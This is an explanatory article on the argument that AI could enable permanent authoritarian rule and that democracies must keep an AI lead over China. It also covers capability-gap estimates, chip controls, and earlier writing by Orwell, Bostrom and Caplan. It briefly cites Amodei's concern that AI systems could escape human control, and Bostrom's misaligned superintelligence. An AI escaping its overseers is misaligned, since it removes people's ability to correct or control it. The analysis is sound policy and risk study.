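# Authoritarian lock-in as the case for a democratic lead in AI

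## Powerful AI, autocracy and the US-China gap

Some AI executives and security strategists believe that very capable AI could make a dictatorship permanent, an outcome known as authoritarian lock-in. They argue that an autocratic state that built such AI first could put down opposition at home for good and dictate terms to every other country. They conclude that the United States and its democratic allies must stay ahead in AI, above all of China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

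Advocates of a democratic lead want to preserve the margin in AI capability, counted in months or years, that the United States and allied democracies hold over autocracies. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is one of the most prominent. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two ways the contest with China could go and supplies several of the estimates below. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the debate, since it competes with Chinese developers and is asking Washington for restrictions that would hamper them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the paper came out on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating controls on chip exports.

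### Powerful AI

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds top human experts across most intellectual work and can act on its own in a very large number of copies. The number of copies matters as much as the skill, because a million AI chemists as good as the best human chemist, working day and night, would amount to a larger research establishment than any state has ever had. Anthropic calls roughly this level of ability a "country of geniuses in a data center".

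Superintelligence is a stronger term, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts. American officials have lately used it more loosely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, calls the processors that already train and run today's models "super intelligence" chips (BIS 2026).

Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and the military balance to exist by 2028. It bases this partly on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. It also says that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which could make progress self-reinforcing.

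Outside measurements show rapid improvement. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. It also pointed to a 40 percent acceleration in the measurements of METR, a group that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete.

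No score on either test marks the arrival of powerful AI, so someone can accept the whole trend and still doubt that by 2028 it will produce a machine that can do everything a leading scientist does.

### Autocracy and lock-in

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers in a free election. Regimes of the World, a standard classification from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, uses the judgements of many country experts to sort regimes into four types. In a closed autocracy, citizens have no multiparty election for either the head of government or the legislature. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but fraud or restrictions on parties, the press and civic groups keep them from being free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that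 constrain the executive and protect individual rights.

V-Dem classes China and North Korea as closed autocracies and Russia as an electoral autocracy. The simple definition covers all three, but the debate about AI is overwhelmingly about China. Anthropic gives the practical reason that only China and the United States have well-funded laboratories with highly talented staff working close to the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models.

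Most autocracies mostly leave private life alone as long as people keep out of politics. Totalitarian autocracies also try to control private life and belief, as Stalin did in the Soviet Union and Hitler did in Germany. Past rulers needed large numbers of police and informers to do this, which is one reason AI enters the discussion.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once established, is very unlikely ever to end, whatever people inside or outside it do. Authoritarian lock-in can be domestic, when an autocracy becomes irremovable within its own borders, or global, when one comes to rule or dominate the world and no free country remains to outlast it. (Anthropic also writes of "locking in" an American lead of one to two years over China. That is the everyday phrase, for securing something for a time.)

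A regime can last a long time without being locked in. North Korea's regime is durable: the Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s and two successions from father to son. The Soviet Union was also durable, lasting 74 years from the 1917 revolution, but its final collapse took only a few years.

If a regime has a constant 1 percent risk of falling each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 46 percent for 78 years, which is how long North Korea's regime has lasted, and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk below 0.07 percent. Surviving 78 years is only about twice as probable at that risk as at 1 percent, so North Korea's record is poor evidence that its risk is that low. Nothing yet shows that the regime is locked in. It depends heavily on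 trade with China, its leader is mortal, and its soldiers and police could change sides. The argument about AI needs some reason to think that the yearly risk could fall close to zero and stay there.

### The gap at the end of 2026

The best general estimates put Chinese models somewhat more than half a year behind American ones, which means that China's best model today scores about as well as the best American model did that long ago. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

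Epoch AI has made the most direct comparison. Every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The data end in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode published as text in late 2026, gives six and a half months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, starts from six to seven. These estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk relies on Epoch AI's work for its baseline.

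The ChinaTalk article then adds two months to the American lead, because Epoch AI dates each model by its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The size of the adjustment is a personal estimate, but its direction seems right.

Several other figures measure something narrower. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks alone. Both are Chinese open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed like closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten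 months.

Later tests were less favorable to China. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index and places the newer GLM-5.3 at the far end of AISI's range. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn software flaws into working attacks. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. Hacking skill matters directly to the balance of power between states, but a country may lag by more or less in science, planning or persuasion.

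People also cite Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This does not measure the US-China gap, because it groups models by how their developers release them, not by country. OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models, and Alibaba offers some of its strongest models only through its own online service. The best open models of early 2026 were Chinese, so the figure is still a rough indication of the US-China gap. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private, which could make the figure less reliable.

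Reports from the last months of the year mostly describe a widening American lead. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The top American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A month earlier the two countries' best scores were 58 and 46, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* on the Chinese technology news site ITHome. Artificial Analysis had also just rebuilt the index, so that 60 percent of the weight now falls on private questions or hidden answers. Developers can tune a model to public questions, and ITHome attributes much of the new gap between open and closed models to the loss of scores gained that way. If so, earlier comparisons overstated the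 Chinese models' abilities. Tom's Hardware also reports a projection that the gap could grow to nine months, though points on the index do not convert into months.

Chinese state media give a different account. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the four-month lag of open models corresponds to 8 points, about 5 percent of the leading model's score.

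The impression that China is about to catch up has nonetheless persisted in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, attributes it more to anxiety than to measurement. Qian argues that American observers mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and raw resources, such as abundant electricity, for usable capability.

The rivalry is about more than who has the best model, however. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Fortune showing that Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models, and that they made up 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025. Anthropic concedes that a government could more than make up for slightly weaker AI by putting it to work faster in its economy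 and security services. This matters in a debate about dictatorship because a police force may have little need for the very best model.

### Chips and export controls

Advanced chips are the scarce input to AI. Developers need enormous numbers of them to train and run models, and companies in the United States and allied countries supply nearly all of the best ones. The United States restricts sales to China of these chips and the machines for making them.

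The resulting imbalance in computing power, or compute, is far larger than the gap between the models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Each further step in capability takes several times the compute of the one before, so IFP estimates that this advantage should give a lead of only about 13 months. By its estimate, Chinese developers then recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case American. The size of that recovery is the weak part of the estimate, because IFP calibrated it on a few pieces of evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk describes such evidence as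 scarce.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips. American rules covered shipments of chips, so these companies could still use the same chips remotely in data centres in other countries. BIS moved to close that route in November 2026. Under the new rule, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give Chinese customers remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train a leading model. Companies already providing access above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.

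Signs of strain appeared quickly. Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had delayed releases because it lacked chips. The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its controls, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A successful court challenge or a change of policy in Washington would reopen the route, and part of the American lead depends on keeping it closed.

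## The argument and its premises

Six texts published between June 2024 and June 2026 contain most of the modern case for a democratic lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote three of them, and a fourth is Anthropic's *2028* paper, so these four are not independent of one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote one each. The texts differ over what would happen if democracies fell behind.

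### The case from 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner published the starkest version in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as able as a skilled human, might arrive around 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would soon follow. A country with superintelligence could make decades of military progress in a few years. He compared a lead of one to three years with the technological edge that let the American-led coalition crush Iraq's army in the 1991 Gulf War, and he thought a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself quickly. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because the leading country could find and disable them.

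At home, Aschenbrenner argued, a dictator could replace police officers and soldiers with machines that obeyed only him, removing the danger of a coup or a revolt. No past dictatorship had proved permanent, but superintelligence could eliminate nearly all the threats that had brought them down. He was less sure that the CCP would act on this, writing that he did not know its intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. He judged the risk from its record, including the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the internment of a million Uyghurs and the threats against Taiwan. He said he trusted democracy because it can correct its errors, and did not claim to know the right values.

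Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety. He expected American developers with a lead of only two months to rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of China, whereas a two-year lead would let them pause for six months to make sure they controlled their systems. He dismissed a treaty as a substitute, because a state that cheated could gain a decisive edge within months. He wanted the United States to make its victory certain first and then offer China a bargain. If China accepted limits on dangerous technology, it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

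That bargain is in tension with his warning about permanent dictatorship. A Chinese government that accepted it would stay in power with an American promise not to interfere, and some of the "peaceful" technology might well be useful to its police.

Altman made a milder case to a wider audience a month later. In a Washington Post article of 25 July 2024 (quoted at length in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*), he wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian regimes would use AI to "cement and expand their power", and that there was "no third option". Axios (2024), which interviewed him before publication, reported his more specific warning that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would force foreign companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their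 own citizens and build new cyberweapons.

Altman did not mention robot armies or a decisive military victory, and he did not explain how a regime would become impossible to remove. He concentrated on what Washington should do, asking for better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. OpenAI, which needs the data centres, stood to gain from much of this.

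Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was mostly about the good that AI could do, but it also proposed an "entente strategy" for democracies. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and he worried that it would improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats depend on. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. Under his strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually find it better to stop competing and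 take the same deal.

Amodei credited the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the idea, wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Amodei's hopes went well beyond Aschenbrenner's bargain. He thought democracies with the best AI could get uncensored information past autocratic governments and give dissidents expert AI advice, which might gradually weaken those governments from within. He also thought even a temporary advantage might become durable and produce an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union fell. Taken literally, that would also be a kind of lock-in, in which democracies stayed dominant.

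In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised American observers, Amodei said that a country two years ahead could spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe. He said a country could get such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. He favoured a good deal of holding back, through export controls, because speeding up uses the time for care that the lead was meant to provide. He added that one law could cover all American companies, but no law binds both the United States and China.

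By the end of 2025 Anthropic was putting more weight on who would set the terms for everyone else. On 2 December its head of national security, Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that the leading country in AI "will shape the 21st-century global order". The testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), divided the competition into building the best models, spreading them around the world and adopting them at home. Chhabra warned that the United States could get ahead on models and still lose if its companies and government were slow to use them.

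Amodei described a much darker danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the essay as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei argued that an autocracy with powerful AI would no longer depend on people to carry out its orders, and that a large advantage in AI could let one country overpower the rest. Together these raised the possibility of a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He stressed that he was describing risks and not claiming they were likely.

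Amodei also ranked the actors who worried him, with the CCP first, followed by democracies competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Neither Aschenbrenner's chapter nor Altman's article contains a similar list. Amodei wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI but to rule out using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens.

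In response to objections, he conceded that nuclear deterrence might still hold, but said that AI might find submarines or interfere with the people who operate the weapons, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Other states could defend themselves only with comparable AI, and a leader whose AI designed its own successor might pull away from them. Finally, even a stable balance between several AI powers could produce an outcome that Altman's "no third option" did not allow for, a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no power can conquer the others but each can crush its own population.

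Anthropic's *2028* paper, from May 2026, described a continuing contest to shape the values, rules and norms of a world with advanced AI, and rejected the idea of a race that one side wins for good. Chhabra's three dimensions became three of its four "fronts". The fourth, resilience, concerned which countries could stay politically stable while AI changed their economies. The paper described no world dictatorship or conquest. It also omitted Amodei's warning about democratic governments, perhaps because Anthropic was trying to persuade one of them.

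Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. Anthropic's introduction to the bad one describes Chinese firms overtaking America, but in the scenario itself their models are still a few months behind, which is close to the gap at the end of 2026. China gains ground by putting AI to use faster, hacking more effectively and selling cheap data centres and models to poorer countries.

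The rejection of a finish line is also only partial. Anthropic wrote that 2026 might come to look like America's "breakaway opportunity" and described a lead that reinforces itself as it attracts allies, customers and talent. A contest in which the leader can break away has something like a finish line. Without that possibility, the loser of one round can recover in the next, so there is less reason to hurry.

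In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei returned to military supremacy, writing that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also called AI-driven repression "potentially permanent". But his terms for other countries had become more generous. He wrote that the world's most powerful nations should be democracies, "or at least" that strong protections against AI repression should exist. Countries that were not natural allies could join the coalition if they met its standards, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. One standard was giving up AI-powered repression, so an autocracy could join only by surrendering some of the power that Aschenbrenner's bargain would have let it keep.

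### Six premises

None of these authors lays out every step of the argument in order. Pieced together from their texts, it needs six claims:

- Arrival: powerful AI is coming soon, probably within a few years.
- Dominance: a lead in such AI gives a state power over other states.
- Permanence: an autocrat could use such AI to end every threat to his rule.
- Disposition: the leading autocracy, in practice the CCP, would use it that way at home and would use its power abroad to dominate others.
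- Asymmetry: a democracy with the same power would remain correctable, meaning that its citizens could still remove their leaders and reverse their mistakes.
- Means: democracies can get and keep a lead, and the risks of seeking one are worth taking.

Dominance and Permanence concern what AI would make possible, while Disposition concerns what a particular government would choose to do. Someone can think AI could make a dictatorship permanent and still doubt that Beijing wants to rule the world. A democratic lead could remove the danger only if Asymmetry holds, since otherwise the lead would only change who poses it. A person who accepts every premise except Means might prefer a treaty to a race.

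Less obviously, Arrival also supports Means. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If powerful AI didn't arrive until 2040, export controls might no longer give any advantage by then.

The table shows who asserts each premise and on what evidence.

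| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Altman, in Ma and Axios | Amodei | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Yes, AGI around 2027. Extrapolates from more computing power and better algorithms. | Assumes fast progress. | Yes, perhaps within one or two years of January 2026. Cites scaling laws and AI that writes code for its successors. | Yes, by 2028. Same evidence as Amodei. |
| Dominance | Yes, with a lead of one to three years or possibly months. Gulf War comparison. | In a weak form: data demands and cyberweapons. Quotes Vladimir Putin on AI and world rule. | Yes, as a risk too serious to run. Thought experiments about a "country of geniuses". | In a weaker form: a changed military balance and influence over rules. Cites the hacking ability of its own Claude Mythos Preview. |
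| Permanence | Yes. Reasons that obedient machines would end coups and revolts. | Regimes would "cement" their power. No mechanism for making it permanent. | "Potentially permanent". Reasons that rulers would no longer need human enforcers. | Stronger and wider repression. Cites surveillance in Xinjiang. |
| Disposition | Unsure of the CCP's intentions. Infers the risk from its record. | Yes, for authoritarian regimes in general. Cites China's aim to lead in AI by 2030. | Yes at home, where it "may even be the default outcome". Cites China's surveillance state. | Yes. Cites censorship, hacking and exports of surveillance technology. Chhabra adds speeches by Xi Jinping. |
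| Asymmetry | Yes. Trusts error correction and the American constitution. | Yes. Says democracies would share the benefits. | Only with new legal limits. Ranks democracies second among the threats. | Largely assumed. Elected governments should set the rules. |
| Means | Yes. Lock down the laboratories, build in America and seek a two-year lead. | Yes. Security, infrastructure, export rules and a coalition. | Yes. Chip controls that buy time for safety. | Yes. Chip controls and limits on distillation could secure 12 to 24 months. |

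Arrival rests on measured trends and a forecast based on them. Nobody has had powerful AI yet, so the support for Dominance and Permanence comes from analogy and reasoning about what such a system could do. A long historical record supports Disposition, but much of it concerns how the CCP treats people inside China, and less of it bears on how it would treat other countries. Asymmetry gets the thinnest defence, and Amodei is the only one of the four who says democracies would have to pass laws to secure it.

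The full argument requires all six premises to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent. The premises are not independent, since a very fast Arrival would also make Dominance more likely, so the true figure could be higher. But the calculation explains why proponents emphasize the stakes so heavily. Amodei argues this way about nuclear deterrence. He grants that it may well keep working, but thinks the risk that it won't is too great to take.

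An appeal to the stakes works less well for Means, because hurrying to build AI is also a gamble with very high stakes. Amodei himself thinks that AI systems could escape human control with catastrophic results. In January 2026 he called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was calling on the industry to pace its progress.

### Four claims that often run together

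When proponents warn that an autocracy might "win" in AI, they may mean any of four things. An autocracy could conquer or subjugate the world. It could make itself impossible to remove at home. It could control the rules and norms for how everyone uses AI. Or a tight race could leave no time to make AI safe. Proponents often move between these claims within a few paragraphs, but each needs different premises, and only some of the claims require democracies to be first.

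Global conquest requires all the premises to hold, and Dominance to hold in its strongest form. The autocracy would also need a lead, probably a large one. In Amodei's analogy of Marines fighting swordsmen, the lead is three years, and Aschenbrenner's usual figure is one to three years. China is about half a year behind, so it would have to catch up and then build a much larger lead. Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 does not go nearly that far. Conquest becomes a nearer prospect only if a lead of a few months is enough, as Aschenbrenner thought possible, and that depends on how fast AI can improve itself once it does most of the research. Someone who doubts that AI would rapidly improve itself should worry much less about conquest.

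The claim about rules and norms depends on a milder form of Dominance, because customers can spread a country's standards without any threat of force. A lead in capability helps but may not be decisive. Countries that rely on Chinese data centres and models would give Beijing influence over them even if American models were better, and Anthropic describes this in its bad scenario. The harm is real but much easier to undo than control by force, because a government can replace a supplier or rewrite a standard, as several did when they removed the Chinese company Huawei from their telephone networks. This influence would amount to lock-in only if it also helped local rulers become irremovable. Anthropic says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

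The argument that a lead gives time for safety does not depend on the rival being a dictatorship. A cautious country's problem is that its rival will not slow down with it and no common authority can make both do so. A democracy outside the reach of American law could pose the same problem. A lead might therefore still be worth having even if Asymmetry and Permanence were both false.

This claim requires the cautious side to be ahead and to use its lead for caution. If the United States were two years ahead and spent six months on safety, as Amodei suggested, it would still be eighteen months ahead. With today's gap, the same pause would use up nearly all of the lead. Months of the lead spent on safety also no longer protect against conquest, so a proponent who wants a lead for both purposes needs a bigger one than either purpose requires alone. Having a lead also doesn't oblige a company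 to use it for safety. American developers race each other too, which is why Amodei wants a common legal framework for them.

A government can use AI to make itself irremovable without being the first to build it or dominating other countries. Its competitors are its own citizens, who have no powerful AI, so it needs only AI good enough to watch and control them. Amodei concedes this in his *Nineteen Eighty-Four* scenario, where the powers are evenly matched and every autocracy among them is still very hard to overthrow. An American lead of 12 to 24 months would by itself mean only that Beijing reached the necessary level of AI 12 to 24 months after Washington.

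How democracies get their lead also matters. Denying China chips delays the day when its government has AI capable enough for lock-in. If democracies speed up their own work instead, that day comes no later, and it might come sooner, since Chinese developers could distil the stronger American models. Altman's call for more American data centres therefore does little about this danger, while the export controls that Anthropic wants could help for as long as they worked.

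Democracies could still use a lead to help people under an autocracy. They could try to get uncensored information to those people, as Amodei proposed in 2024, or offer the autocracy access to advanced AI if it gave up AI-powered repression, as he proposed in 2026. Both plans depend on what democracies choose to do once they are ahead, and a government that believed AI was keeping it in power would have strong reasons to refuse the second offer. Aschenbrenner's plan would give up most of this influence in exchange for China's cooperation on dangerous technology. That might be reasonable if it avoided a war, but it would leave the Chinese people facing the permanent dictatorship he warned about.

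## Permanent dictatorship in earlier writing on existential risk

The fear of a permanent dictatorship is decades older than the argument for a democratic lead in AI. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), George Orwell pictured such a regime as a boot stamping on a human face for ever and explained how it might survive. From 2002, researchers studying existential risks, which are threats to humanity's entire future, developed the idea in more detail. They shared many of Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's worries but often disagreed with them about whom to fear.

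### Orwell's three superstates

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three dictatorships, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, dominate the earth and fight a war that never ends. No state can conquer the others, but the ruling parties don't need victory because the war helps them keep their people fervent. Orwell wrote that the three states prop one another up "like three sheaves of corn".

A forbidden book inside Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* lists four ways a ruling group can fall. Foreigners can conquer it, its inefficiency can drive the masses to revolt, a strong and discontented middle group can form, or the rulers can lose the confidence and will to govern. The book says the deciding factor is the rulers' own state of mind. The Party watches its members through two-way televisions, and one of the few scientific problems it still works on is how to discover, against a person's will,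 what he is thinking.

No country in this world is free, so nobody has a better neighbour to envy or flee to. Dictatorship is locked in within each of the three states, so it is locked in globally, although no state dominates the others. Amodei fears the same pattern among evenly matched AI powers.

### Why tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A terminal risk either kills its victims or permanently ruins their chance of living the life they want. Terminal risks therefore include life imprisonment for a person and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is both terminal and global, meaning that it affects all of humankind. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

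A tyranny can be an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it ruled the world for ever, because humanity could not recover.

Under this definition, domestic lock-in in China would be terminal for more than a billion people but not existential, because the rest of humanity would keep its future. A regime also need not be cruel to qualify. Bostrom's "crunches" are cases in which people live on but never develop into a "posthuman" civilisation, one with abilities far beyond ours. For example, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement could take over the world and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. He also gave the example of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most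 of the conditioned and drugged citizens are content. Anyone who doubts that humanity ought to become posthuman will find Huxley's world less obviously a catastrophe than Orwell's.

Bostrom also described "shrieks", in which humanity does reach that stage but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A repressive world government could cause one. He suggested in 2002 that a small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. He wrote of the machine's "owners or designers", who could just as well be the staff of an American company as autocrats. Bostrom roughly ranked his scenarios by probability, and he put a repressive world government below a takeover by an uploaded human mind and a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. He based the ranking on his own judgement, without data on any of these events.

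A short later paper, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006), used the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One could form if someone gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop everyone else from catching up. A singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough.

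He saw advantages in a good singleton. It could end arms races and, if created in time, stop a single state from using a technological breakthrough against everyone else. The danger was that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state goes wrong today, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. A good one might guard against going bad by keeping a variety of societies within it.

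### Caplan on how totalitarian states end

The most detailed early treatment of permanent dictatorship is "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Caplan had already posted its central argument online at Econlib (2005). He asked whether past totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. Such states are not a global catastrophic risk if they always collapse, but if the past ones ended by accident, a future regime could learn from their mistakes.

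Caplan concluded that the ends of past totalitarian regimes had mostly been lucky accidents. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home and fell only to crushing military defeat, in a war Hitler chose against the advice of generals who wanted a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then softened the systems because they did not want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping turned China towards markets. The Soviet Union later collapsed after its leaders picked a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, when they could have considered only hardliners. Caplan stressed that communist rule was most secure when conditions were worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so failure alone did not bring these governments down.

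That made succession the weak point, and the free world made the problem worse. High officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could keep its future leaders from losing faith by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would also lose access to new ideas. It would then fall behind and might eventually become so weak that foreign countries could overthrow it at little risk.

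Caplan admitted that he had few cases to work with, since the whole Soviet bloc amounts to roughly one observation. North Korea's second handover from father to son, in 2011, brought no liberalisation, which gives his argument some support. But North Korea also shows a gap in the argument, because nuclear weapons and Chinese backing can protect a country that has fallen very far behind.

In Caplan's account, the dilemma disappears if there is no free world. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without any rival overtaking it, and its officials would have no better society to compare with their own. Orwell's arrangement of superstates would be nearly as stable, as long as all of them stayed poor and repressive. The main danger to it would be part of one superstate breaking away and liberalising.

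The technologies Caplan considered dangerous are quite unlike those in today's debate. He thought better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but do little to keep the regime in power, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. In his view, the threat to such a regime came from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. He therefore worried about brain scans that could detect doubt, drugs that made people docile, genetic screening or engineering for loyalty, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He accepted that fax machines and photocopiers had helped undermine communism, but he did not expect every future technology to do the same.

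Caplan's chapter discusses AI only in a footnote, which responds to Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan found it "highly implausible" that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough to do so, given modern communications. The short American lead over China fits his view fairly well, but it cannot show what would happen once AI starts to improve itself.

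### Caplan's estimates and his fear of world government

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He called the exercise guesswork, but he preferred a number to calling the risk "serious". He repeated the overall figure on his blog, at Econlib (2008). The chapter also gives his estimates under particular conditions:

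| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they choose | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

In Caplan's estimates, the risk varies about threefold depending on who controls genetic screening, and 250-fold between a world with today's number of countries and a world with only one. Part of the 250-fold difference comes from the question itself, because a world government of any kind is hard to imagine while nearly 200 countries remain independent. The figures also imply that Caplan gave a single world state at most a 20 percent chance of arising, since a higher chance would by itself have pushed his overall estimate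 above 5 percent.

A later calculation, which people in the effective altruism movement debated online, gives a far lower probability of about 1 in 30,000. It multiplies a 10 percent chance that AI at some point gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3 percent chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 percent chance that the regime can then entrench itself permanently. The two estimates cover different events, since Caplan included slow political routes and required the regime to last only a thousand years. Even so, a gap of more than a thousandfold shows how little evidence constrains either estimate.

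Caplan expected the danger to come from well-meaning democracies. He thought countries would unite democratically or not at all. The European Union had gone perhaps halfway to a regional government, other regions might copy it, and the resulting blocs might merge over several centuries. Fear of shared dangers could speed this up. He imagined a global environmental agency that needed so much power over national economies that it gradually became a government. Bostrom had suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and that no free country would then be left outside it.

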